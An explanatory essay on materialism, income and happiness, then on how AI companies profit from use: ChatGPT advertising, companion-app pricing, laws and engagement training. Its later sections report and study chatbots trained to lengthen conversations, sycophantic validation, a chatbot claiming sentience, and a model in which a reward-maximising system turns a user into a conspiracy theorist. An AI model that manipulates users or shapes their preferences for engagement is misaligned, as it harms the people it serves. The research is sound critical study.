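Psychologists have studied individuals instead of countries. They define materialism as giving great importance to money and to possessions that convey status. *The relationship between materialism and personal well-being* (Dittmar, Bond and colleagues, 2014) combined 259 independent samples and found that more materialistic people tend to have lower wellbeing. The correlation was −0.19 for the most widely used questionnaires, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

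A correlation of that size is real but weak. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 44 per cent of people with above-average materialism also have above-average wellbeing, compared with about 56 per cent of the rest. The link was weaker still for life satisfaction, at around −0.13 to −0.15. It was strongest for poor self-image and for risky behaviour such as compulsive buying. Some overlap between materialism and compulsive buying is inevitable, since compulsive shoppers are likely to say that possessions matter. Correlations based only on questions about money were just −0.08 to −0.11.

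A later meta-analysis, *Associations between two conceptualizations of materialism and subjective wellbeing in China* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2022), pooled studies of more than 52,000 people and found a similar correlation of −0.205 between materialistic values and subjective wellbeing. It found no significant link between wellbeing and extrinsic aspirations, which are goals such as wealth and popularity. Wanting to be rich may therefore do little harm by itself, and the harm may come from expecting possessions to bring happiness.

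But unhappiness might also cause materialism. One standard questionnaire asks whether people would be happier if they could afford to buy more things, and someone who is already miserable has more reason to agree. Lonely people may also turn to possessions for comfort. In *Breaking the Loop*, Moldes, Zaleskiewicz and Gąsiorowska (2024) reviewed 72 studies of materialism and social wellbeing, which includes loneliness and the quality of relationships. They found a correlation of −0.18 and evidence that each affects the other. A lonely person who shops for status may have less time for friends and become lonelier.

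Feeling poor could also cause both materialism and unhappiness. As evidence against this, Wei and Guo (2026), in *Materialism Profiles Across Levels of Subjective Family Economic Status*, studied 1,641 students at Chinese vocational colleges and found similar proportions of highly materialistic students at every level of perceived family wealth.

Experiments can show the direction of causation, at least for short-lived effects. Moldes and Ku (2020), in *Materialistic cues make us miserable*, combined 27 experiments in which researchers exposed people to something materialistic and then measured their wellbeing or their behaviour towards others. In one, 92 Chinese students waited beside a computer whose screensaver showed either luxury fashion advertisements or ordinary ones, and those who saw the luxury advertisements reported lower satisfaction with life. In another, interviewers questioned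 people in front of either a Prada window or a plain building, and those in front of the Prada window felt more deprived. Across the experiments, the cues lowered individual wellbeing by 0.39 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

That average is probably too high. Many of the samples were small, and small studies are more likely to be published when they find an effect. The three largest adult samples gave effects of −0.28, −0.10 and +0.10. Researchers also took their measurements within minutes of showing the advertisements, so the drop may not last. Where both groups saw advertisements, the experiment compared luxury products with ordinary ones, so it could not show whether advertisements for ordinary products such as soap do any harm. These experiments support Hamilton's narrower point that pictures of luxury can make people feel worse about what they have.

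### When a neighbour wins the lottery

Neighbours' incomes often rise and fall together. If one family starts spending more and others follow, they may be copying it, or a new factory nearby may have raised everyone's pay. A lottery win separates the two explanations because it makes one household richer without changing its neighbours' incomes.

*Peers' Income and Financial Distress* (Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick, 2018) tests whether a lottery winner's neighbours go bankrupt more often when the prize is larger. The study matched lottery winners with bankruptcies in one Canadian province, where a postal code typically covers only 13 households. It used 7,377 postal codes with a single winner of between C$1,000 and C$150,000. Because prize size is random, postal codes with large and small prizes should otherwise be alike, and they were on the 21 characteristics the researchers checked.

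A prize of C$29,229, equal to a year's median income in these areas, raised bankruptcies among the winner's close neighbours by 6.6 per cent over the year of the win and the next two, or about one extra bankruptcy for every 33 such prizes. A prize of C$100,000 raised them by 11 per cent. The size of the prize had no detectable relationship with bankruptcies before the win, or with those among households slightly further away.

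Winners' neighbours who went bankrupt after a larger prize had more valuable houses and cars but not more valuable furniture, which makes sense if they were keeping up in ways other people could see. They also held more shares and other securities, so some may have taken risks to pay for this spending. Borrowing rose more in postal codes with larger prizes, although the credit records include the winners themselves. The bankruptcy papers list what people owned but not when they bought it, so they can't show that anyone bought a car because a neighbour had won.

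The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. An earlier draft, *Does Inequality Cause Financial Distress?* (Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick, 2016), reported a rise of 2.4 per cent for every C$1,000. If that rate were constant, the C$29,229 prize would produce a rise of about 70 per cent.

Even so, this is the best evidence for any part of the affluenza account, because chance assigned the households as an experiment would, and the outcome was real financial distress. It also supports Frank's version over Hamilton's, because these households didn't need advertising to want a new car when they could see one next door.

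### Australia's debts

Hamilton's own evidence on borrowing came from national figures. He reported that in the ten years to 2005, personal debt per Australian household rose from a little over $6,000 to more than $14,000, and housing loans rose from around $22,000 to $77,000. Incomes were growing too, so he ruled out hardship and blamed a spending spree. But housing accounted for about $55,000, or 87 per cent, of the total increase of about $63,000. Borrowing for goods such as barbecues and plasma televisions must therefore fall mainly within the remaining $8,000, though some owners will have borrowed against their homes to buy them.

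Housing debt rose by 250 per cent in a single decade, while new houses took about fifty years to double in size, or 15 per cent a decade at a steady pace. That timing doesn't fit Hamilton's view that the housing loans were also luxury fever, driven by people wanting so much more space. Mortgage rates meanwhile fell from about 10 per cent to about 7, and at the lower rate the same monthly payment repays a 25-year loan nearly 30 per cent larger. When many buyers can borrow more and the number of houses near jobs hardly changes, prices go up. A family buying a forty-year-old bungalow then needs a much bigger loan for the same number of rooms.

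Battin and Ramsay, in *Australian Affluence and the Left*, make house prices central to their criticism of Hamilton. They note that average mortgage repayments in Sydney had reached $398 a week in 2006, when average full-time pay was about $1,036 before tax. Hamilton blamed "mortgage stress" on acquisitiveness, but Battin and Ramsay blame financial deregulation and tax rules that rewarded property speculation, such as the 1999 cut in capital gains tax and "negative gearing", which lets landlords deduct losses on a property from their other taxable income.

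They also criticize Hamilton's praise of downshifters because his income figures leave out wealth, which partly determines who is free to downshift. A family earning $60,000 that owns its home may be better off than one earning $80,000 with a large mortgage. They argue that some people overwork because government policy leaves others without enough work.

Battin and Ramsay accept Galbraith's dependence effect and much of Hamilton's description, including the waste, the long hours and the ostentatious houses. But unlike Hamilton, they see overconsumption as a product of inequality, which appeals to individual restraint can't cure. The Canadian lottery results give that view some support. They go too far in saying that Hamilton's abundance would "quite simply fall away" without private debt, because real incomes had also risen steeply, but their case on the debt figures is stronger than his.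 Some of the rise in house prices may reflect the rivalry for good locations that Frank describes, but that rivalry can arise without advertising.

### Does more money make people happier?

If extra income brought no happiness, the affluenza account's conclusion that people grow richer without growing happier would hold whatever effect advertising had. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people in a country are happier than poorer ones, but that the country as a whole doesn't seem to become happier as it grows richer. He suggested that people judge their income by what others earn, so a rise for everyone makes no one happier.

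The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, that satisfaction generally rises as countries grow, and that the benefit doesn't stop at any income. The United States was an exception, with decades of growth and no gain in average happiness. Easterlin and his colleagues replied that growth and satisfaction rise and fall together over a few years, but not over longer periods.

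Researchers have also disagreed about whether happiness keeps rising with income within one country. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth later used a phone app to ask more than 33,000 working Americans at random moments how they felt, and found no such plateau. Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. They reported in 2023 that happiness kept rising with income for most people, but levelled off at around $100,000 for roughly the least happy fifth.

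In these studies, happiness rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds about as much happiness as going from $100,000 to $200,000. Each extra dollar adds less happiness but still adds some, which is evidence against Hamilton's claim that people who reach their target income feel no happier.

The study by Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers doesn't refute Easterlin, however, because it compared richer with poorer people at one time. If happiness depended entirely on being richer than others, the rich would still be happier in such comparisons, but growth wouldn't raise average happiness. Only data on changes over time can show whether it does, and Easterlin and his critics disagree about those data. In the regression by Michel and colleagues, national income had only a weak positive link with satisfaction, which became stronger once they took advertising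 into account. If advertising causes dissatisfaction, rising advertising might therefore cancel part of the benefit of growth.

### The five links for advertising

| Link | Verdict for advertising |
|---|---|
| A seller earns more when people consume more | True, but each seller profits from its own brand's sales, even if total consumption stays the same |
| The seller's stimulus makes people want more | Weak for familiar brands on television; unproven for wants as a whole |
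| Comparison keeps wants ahead of income | Well supported, but it works without advertising |
| People buy and borrow more | Supported when a neighbour grows richer; unproven as an effect of advertising |
| They are no better off | Too strong for income in general; plausible for spending on status |

Hamilton's best remaining argument, which connects the second link to the third, is that advertising may affect people more by showing them rich lives than by selling them products. The luxury experiments fit this idea. To test it properly, researchers would have to follow people for years and record which advertisements they saw, whom they compared themselves with and what they then bought.

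## What AI companies are paid to increase

A cereal maker earns a little more from every extra box it sells. A company that runs a chatbot may earn nothing from an extra hour of conversation, or lose money on it, because it pays for the computing power used in every reply. Whether the first link of the affluenza account holds for AI therefore depends on how the company charges.

### Four ways to charge for an hour

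A flat subscription costs the user the same each month, however much they talk. With metered use, the customer pays for each piece of text the model reads or writes. With advertising, other companies pay. In-app purchases are extras that users buy, such as virtual gifts or pictures.

Suppose a chatbot gives 30 replies in an hour and each reply costs the company 0.1 cents, so the hour costs 3 cents. Under metered pricing, the company charges 0.3 cents a reply. Two of the advertising figures come from outside measurements of ChatGPT. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, reviewed more than 400,000 responses for Evertune, a marketing firm, and found advertisements in about 13 per cent of them. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one advertiser paid $1.72 a click. Suppose also that users click on one advertisement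 in 100. For in-app purchases, suppose that one hour in 100 leads to a $10 purchase, of which an app store keeps 30 per cent.

| Source of income | Extra income from one more hour | Profit after 3 cents of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | 0 | −3 cents |
| Metered use | 9 cents | +6 cents |
| Advertising | 6.7 cents | +3.7 cents |
| In-app purchases | 7 cents | +4 cents |

With advertising, the hour loses money if a reply costs more than about 0.22 cents, as a long one from a large model easily might, or if the price of a click falls far enough. Rijo calculates that a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the return they get from Google, and at that price the hour brings in 1 cent. But advertisers may keep overpaying for a long time, as most of the television advertisers that Shapiro and colleagues studied apparently did.

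The subscription result is misleading in the other direction because it leaves out renewal. On a $20 plan, an extra hour of use roughly pays for itself if it makes the subscriber 0.15 percentage points more likely to pay for another month. Subscribers who pay but hardly ever log in are the most profitable, but people who stop using a product tend to cancel it. A subscription company therefore wants its customers to form a habit without using the product heavily. Limits on free use give the company another reason to encourage use, since the people who reach them are the most likely to upgrade.

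Charging by usage seems to be the clearest case of AI companies earning more when customers use more, but most customers who pay this way are businesses and software developers. They see the bill and have a strong reason to keep it down.

### Who sees advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT, and began showing them to Americans on 9 February. By October the programme had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

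The advertisements go to adults on the Free plan and on Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month when it launched in the United States. More expensive personal plans have no advertisements, and neither do business or education plans. OpenAI also shows none to account holders who say they are under 18 or whom its software predicts are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), Free users can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer free messages a day. OpenAI then gives up advertising income from these users but spends less on computing, much as in the table.

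OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly but is still small for a company of its size. At the end of August, OpenAI reported that advertising had reached an annualised $1 billion in less than 200 days (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). ChatGPT then had more than a billion weekly users, so this was about $1 per user per year. The average for people who see advertisements must be higher, since many users pay for plans without them or live in countries that had none yet. By comparison, a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. OpenAI's total annualised revenue had already passed $20 billion in 2025, so advertising probably accounted for less than a twentieth of its income.

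### From conversation to auction

Suppose someone on the Free plan asks for help choosing a mattress. One system writes the answer while a separate one looks for an advertisement. EconoTimes describes the second system's work roughly as follows:

1. It turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and uses them to find advertisements on similar subjects.
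2. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Filters check each candidate for relevance and likely engagement, and apply OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's budget.
4. An auction picks the winner and sets the price.
5. A final check blocks anything that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

Another model then writes a neutral introduction to the advertisement. Because the two systems run separately, a fault in the advertising doesn't delay the answer.

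OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". Usually, such an auction multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. If one mattress company bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.5, it scores 2.0. A rival that bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9 scores 2.7 and wins, but pays about $2.22 a click, the price at which its score would match the runner-up's 2.0. OpenAI recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click, and this pricing may be why the advertiser in Rijo's article paid so much less.

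OpenAI says the information it uses to choose advertisements depends on the country and the user's settings. In the original American test, the company matched advertisements to past chats as well as the current one. In August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a stricter arrangement, in which the system uses only the current topic, the user's general location and the type of device unless the user opts in to more.

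How OpenAI charges for advertisements matters more for the first link than these details do. At first, advertisers paid for views, so every extra reply with an advertisement under it earned OpenAI something. In May, OpenAI let them pay only when someone clicks (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026), and by the end of August most campaigns were charged by the click or aimed for an outcome such as a sale. Under those terms, OpenAI gains more from conversations about things to buy than from long conversations. For example, it can earn a couple of dollars from five minutes of talk about mattresses, while two hours about a bereavement may earn it nothing.

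OpenAI also seems to have more advertising space in ChatGPT than it can sell. Three people familiar with the arrangements told The Information that it had signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic, two advertising technology companies, to fill the unused space. As long as space goes unsold, extra chat mostly adds more unsold space.

### Placements and their rules

The standard advertisement sits below an answer and has the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and a picture. OpenAI has since tried putting several advertisers in one unit, as MarTech reported in *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*. It has also tried rows of products from one shop, which Modern Retail covered in August in *OpenAI brings product carousels to ChatGPT ads* (2026). In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as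 chatbots sponsored by a business. Users can click on the advertisement to start a conversation with one.

On 5 October, OpenAI introduced a larger visual advertisement that appears while ChatGPT is making an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). The format seemed to be live by 10 November, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (Schwartz, 2026). Earlier advertisements came after an answer the user wanted to read anyway, whereas this one fills a wait, as a television commercial does. OpenAI can now earn money while the user has nothing else to look at.

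OpenAI has also changed its advertising rules on sensitive subjects. It originally said that advertisements could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics", and that it would expand as its safeguards improved. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company was allowing some advertisements for health and finance, and had changed its rules four times since March. This doesn't necessarily break the original promise, because OpenAI could allow advertisements for health products while keeping them away from conversations about someone's illness. Its help page still says that its safeguards are meant to keep advertisements out of "sensitive user contexts", but a separate policy, which OpenAI can revise, defines that term.

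### What OpenAI promises and what outsiders have measured

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published before the first advertisement ran, OpenAI promised that advertisements would be clearly labeled and would not influence ChatGPT's answers. It also promised never to sell users' data to advertisers and to keep conversations private from them. It later explained that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. The 2026 document also states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

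Outside researchers have confirmed that ChatGPT's advertisements are clearly separated from its answers on the screen. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first detailed study of these advertisements in August, and three of them discuss it for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026). The study used 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups, and put 335 prompts to ChatGPT in more than 127,000 conversations. The researchers collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, mostly for consumer goods. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports these results.

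The researchers also found that simulated accounts from poorer neighbourhoods saw more advertisements, regardless of the race they represented. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2 per cent for every $1,000 of median household income. If that rate holds across the range, an account from a $100,000 neighbourhood has a little over a third of the odds of one from a $50,000 neighbourhood. This pattern could have arisen without OpenAI targeting poorer people, because advertisers choose where to advertise and the accounts may have led to different kinds of conversation. The researchers found no significant link with race, but thought their sample was too small to settle the matter.

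This finding fits poorly with an account of overconsumption, because people with less money are less able to increase their spending. In addition, people who can afford a better plan see no advertisements.

Estimates of how often advertisements appear differ widely. The simulated accounts saw about three for every 100 conversations, far fewer than Robinson's 13 for every 100 responses. In September, Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* that advertisements appeared in 47 per cent of American desktop users' chats about video games, while Robinson had found them in only 6.7 per cent of responses about games in June. These two figures need not conflict, because a chat can contain many responses. If each response has a 6.7 per cent chance of carrying an advertisement, a chat with nine responses has a 46 per cent chance of containing at least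 one. All these estimates depend heavily on which questions the researchers asked or which users they watched.

It is harder to check whether advertising influences the answers than whether advertisements are labelled. Researchers could ask the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and compare the answers, but they would miss a bias that affected every account. Running advertisements on separate software stops an advertiser from changing a particular answer, but OpenAI still has a general interest in answers that turn a conversation towards shopping.

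The promise about time is the hardest to verify, because only OpenAI knows what its staff are trying to increase. It is also narrow, since a company could ignore minutes and still try to increase messages and return visits. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had set staff a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. That doesn't contradict the promise, which came two months later and concerns something else, but it shows that the company was pursuing a form of engagement before it sold advertisements. Investors value user growth, which gives a company a reason to want more use even when each hour loses money.

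OpenAI argues that advertising pays it for being useful. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told an audience at the Cannes advertising festival that "we're moving from the attention economy to the intelligence economy", AdExchanger reported. Payment by the click gives this argument some support, since a user who never gets a useful answer won't come back to ask about products. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reaches a mixed conclusion using an economic model of a single dominant chatbot company. In the model, advertising can pay for a useful service for people who would otherwise get none. But it also lets the company make its middle plans worse and charge more for the best plan, because users of the best plan then have a poorer alternative. Cheaper computing can lead to fewer advertisements per user, but if costs fall far enough, total advertising revenue rises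 because better answers make each remaining advertisement more valuable.

### Meta, Google, xAI and Anthropic

Meta earns money from conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, without having to put advertisements in them. Since December 2025 it has used what people say to the assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking may see advertisements for boots. An extra hour of chat is worth very little to Meta unless it reveals a new interest. Meta left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea at the start, and said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics in this way.

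Google treats advertising differently in its two main AI products. It shows advertisements by default to all users of AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). But in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, Goldman (2026) noted that Google said in January 2026, two days before OpenAI's announcement, that it had no current plans for advertisements in the Gemini app. Google can wait because it has a very large advertising business elsewhere, and its statement leaves it free to add advertisements to Gemini later.

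Elon Musk went further than OpenAI in August 2025, when he told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions made by Grok, xAI's chatbot. OpenAI says it will never put ads inside its chatbot's advice.

In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements, with no sponsored links beside conversations and no unrequested product placements in Claude's answers. It argued that advertising would give it an incentive to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. OpenAI says it does not act on that incentive. Anthropic also said it would explain its reasons if it changed this policy. Its income still grows with use, because many of its customers are businesses that pay according to how much they use.

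For all four companies, these are statements of policy. The audit of ChatGPT has no equivalent here.

### How companion apps charge

Companion apps make money in the ways that most directly reward attachment. Replika lets people chat for free and sells both a subscription that unlocks a romantic relationship and an in-app currency for things such as clothes for the companion. Character.AI has charged about $10 a month for faster replies and other benefits, and shows advertisements to people who don't pay. Other apps sell tokens that users spend on pictures or voice calls. When xAI launched animated companions in July 2025, it offered them first to subscribers paying $30 a month.

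An in-app purchase comes closest to a play on a slot machine. The average in the numerical example, one $10 purchase in 100 hours, might come from 100 people who each buy one gift or from one person who buys 100. In mobile games, a small minority of players usually accounts for most of the spending. A companion app with the same pattern would gain little by keeping its typical user talking longer, because most of its purchase revenue would come from the few users who are most attached.

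Companion subscriptions also differ from assistant subscriptions in what users lose by cancelling. Someone who cancels ChatGPT can ask a rival the same questions the next day, but someone who cancels Replika may lose a partner's voice or the romantic relationship. Fear of losing the companion can keep users paying even in a month when they hardly talk to it.

### Legal limits

New York and California have laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous conversation that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, has a similar rule on suicide and lets people harmed by a violation sue. Its three-hour reminder, which also suggests taking a break, applies to users the company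 knows are minors.

Neither law restricts how a companion app charges. An earlier version of the California bill would have required companies to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they profit from engagement with companion chatbots, but an inquiry of this kind imposes no limits by itself.

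Laws that predate chatbots also apply to advertisements in them. American law forbids deceptive advertising, including advertisements disguised as independent advice, and European consumer law bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content. Companies can comply with both more easily by placing a labelled advertisement below an answer than by including a paid suggestion in the answer itself.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover an AI companion that pressures a lonely user into buying gifts, but a regulator would have to show both the manipulation and the harm. Under the act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation if they comply with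 other laws.

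## How training for engagement can change what users want

Unlike an advertiser, who can change the commercial but not the product, a chatbot's developer can change the product itself, down to the wording of each reply. The developer can also use records of millions of conversations to learn which wording keeps people talking. If a company wants more engagement, training is the obvious place to create the stimulus that the second link of the affluenza account requires.

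### From ratings to return visits

Most companies turn a language model into a chatbot in roughly the same way:

1. Developers train a base model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing.
2. They train it further on examples of good answers, which people or existing models have written.
3. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people choose the one they prefer.
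4. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer that nobody has rated yet.
5. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Engineers call this stage reinforcement learning.

The last step works the same way whatever the score measures. Training produces a chatbot that gets more messages if the reward model predicts whether the user will write again, and more return visits if it predicts whether the user will come back tomorrow.

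Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant at midnight whether to send her boss an angry email. People comparing answers might prefer the one that tells her to wait until morning. But that answer probably ends the conversation, so one that asks what else her boss has done would score higher on message count. Either answer could score higher on return visits, because good advice also gives her a reason to come back.

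Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that raters judge an answer as soon as they have read it. This works well for computer code, which either runs or doesn't. But it may take months to learn whether advice about a marriage was good, and companies rarely find out. Training on these ratings therefore favours answers that please immediately, even when the company has no interest in longer conversations.

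### Chai's experiment

The clearest early case of training on engagement comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, found paid raters slow and expensive, so they used the behaviour of Chai's users as the rating. They reasoned that people answer a reply that interests them. In each past conversation, they therefore marked all the chatbot's replies as successes except the last one or last few, which counted as failures even if they included a kind and well-timed goodbye.

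They also tried a second label, which marked a reply as a failure if the user pressed a button to get a different one. A reward model learned to predict these labels from millions of examples. At each turn the chatbot wrote four replies, and the app showed the user only the highest-scoring one. The team left the chatbot itself unchanged.

Even so, conversations became up to 70 per cent longer than without the reward model. In a separate test, the team gave different groups of new users different reward models and followed them for 30 days:

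| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most increased return visits the least. Users apparently returned for replies they liked, and did not like some of the replies that kept them typing. A company paid by subscription would therefore choose a different reward model from a company paid by the message.

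Conversations grew by about another 14 per cent when the system chose among 16 replies instead of four, but each turn needed four times as much computing, and Irvine and colleagues stayed with four. They assumed that longer conversations were more entertaining and didn't ask users whether they were glad of the extra time.

### Documented and suspected cases

Later developers have used similar scores to change the chatbot itself. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), developers trained publicly used chat models on a combined score. The main part predicts which answers people prefer, and smaller parts use records of real conversations to predict how users will behave. The developers gave behaviour the smaller role because the records are noisy, but they built the combined score to stand in for engagement, which an algorithm can't optimise directly.

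Another documented case is Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes tuning it with the help of a model that estimates from a finished conversation how likely the user is to return. The researchers say that retention is not the objective in itself, but that a support service can't help people who never come back. They also cite evidence that people who use Ash more improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. That may be because Ash helps them, or because recovering users find it easier to keep up a routine.

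ChatGPT is a partial example of training for engagement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the company has trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it looks at usage patterns when it tests a new version on a small group. This is evidence that OpenAI trained the model for approval and paid some attention to engagement before release, but not that it rewarded the model for longer chats or return visits.

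The claim that general-purpose assistants as a group are trained for engagement is still a suspicion. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, describe these assistants as optimised for continuous engagement. They interviewed 18 people living in the United States who used them for emotional support, and point to features such as constant validation and the lack of natural stopping places. But training on ordinary ratings could produce the same features. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions and found that some ChatGPT users saw closing offers such as "Would you like me to..." as attempts to keep them there. An offer like that can also be useful, so users can't tell from it how the company trained the model.

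Chat records suggest which messages a reward model like Chai's would favour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of very heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, it was more than 50 per cent longer. The romantic messages may not have caused the extra length, because people who are already attached to a chatbot are likely both to talk about love and to keep talking. A reward model trained on such records would still favour those messages, because it only has to predict what comes next.

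### When a longer chat is worth less

Suppose each message in a chat leads to another with probability p. The expected length is then 1/(1 − p), so raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it from 5 messages to 10. Suppose also that the first five messages are worth 2 units each to the user and later ones 0.5, and that the user values the time spent on each message at 1 unit. A chat of exactly five messages then has a net value of 5. A chat of exactly ten has a net value of 2.5, half as much, because the last five messages have a net value of −2.5.

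Real chats vary in length, which lowers both figures because some end before the useful part is over and others run far beyond it. Averaged over all lengths, the net value is about 2.5 when p is 0.8 and 1.1 when p is 0.9. More engagement can still help users. At p = 0.5, chats average only two messages and a net value of 1.9, so users gain when the company raises p to 0.8 and lose when it goes on to 0.9, though its records show longer chats after both increases.

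A company could make this mistake while sincerely trying to please its users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how with a model of online platforms. It compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

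In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without stopping to think. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the thoughtful self's interests as the user's real ones. A session depends on four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item while the thoughtful self is still interested.
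- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the thoughtful self's interest continues.
- m is "moreishness", the probability that an item makes the impulsive self carry on.

The session has two phases. In the first, the thoughtful self is interested and gains v − W from each item. In the second, it has had enough, but the impulsive self keeps going and each item costs W. Adding the phases gives:

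expected length = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | m | Expected length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The sessions in the last two rows are the same length, but one is worth 10 to the user and the other is worth nothing. A company that measures only length can't tell them apart. If it pushes moreishness any higher, the thoughtful self expects visits to leave the user worse off and stops coming. Engagement rises steadily until the user abruptly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

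That ending depends on users correctly predicting how a visit will turn out. Someone who always expects to stay for five minutes could keep losing an hour every evening. The model also includes no measurements of real users, so it shows that engagement and benefit can diverge but not how often they do. A chatbot's offer of another draft or list may act on the impulsive self much as a video site's autoplay does.

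### Changing the person who keeps the score

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users want the same things however long they stay. Galbraith's complaint about advertising was that production changes the wants it then satisfies. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe how an AI system could do the same. In their model, how a user judges the system's actions depends on the user's state of mind, which those actions can change.

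Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whom a system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. Bob initially hates the idea and scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, and it rises with each one after that. A system that plans more than two steps ahead and adds up Bob's scores as they come in will therefore always convert him, even if nobody programmed it to spread conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks use this kind of scoring, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

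They also prove a more general result for cases where a person can change once and never change back. If the system can earn a higher average score from the changed person than from the original, changing the person is the best policy over a long enough period.

Planning less far ahead is only a partial cure. A system that looks only one step ahead won't convert Bob, because it counts his first score of −100 and none of the later gains. But it will choose clickbait, which gets a click today and makes the user trust it less tomorrow. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement the system should try to satisfy:

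| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards turning people into higher scorers, as with Bob |
| The user at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The user at the start | Can prevent a welcome change of mind |
| The user as he would have become without the system | Can't improve on that course |
| The user at each moment, with a ban on changing him | Often leaves the system doing nothing |
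| The user at the next moment only | Still rewards clickbait |
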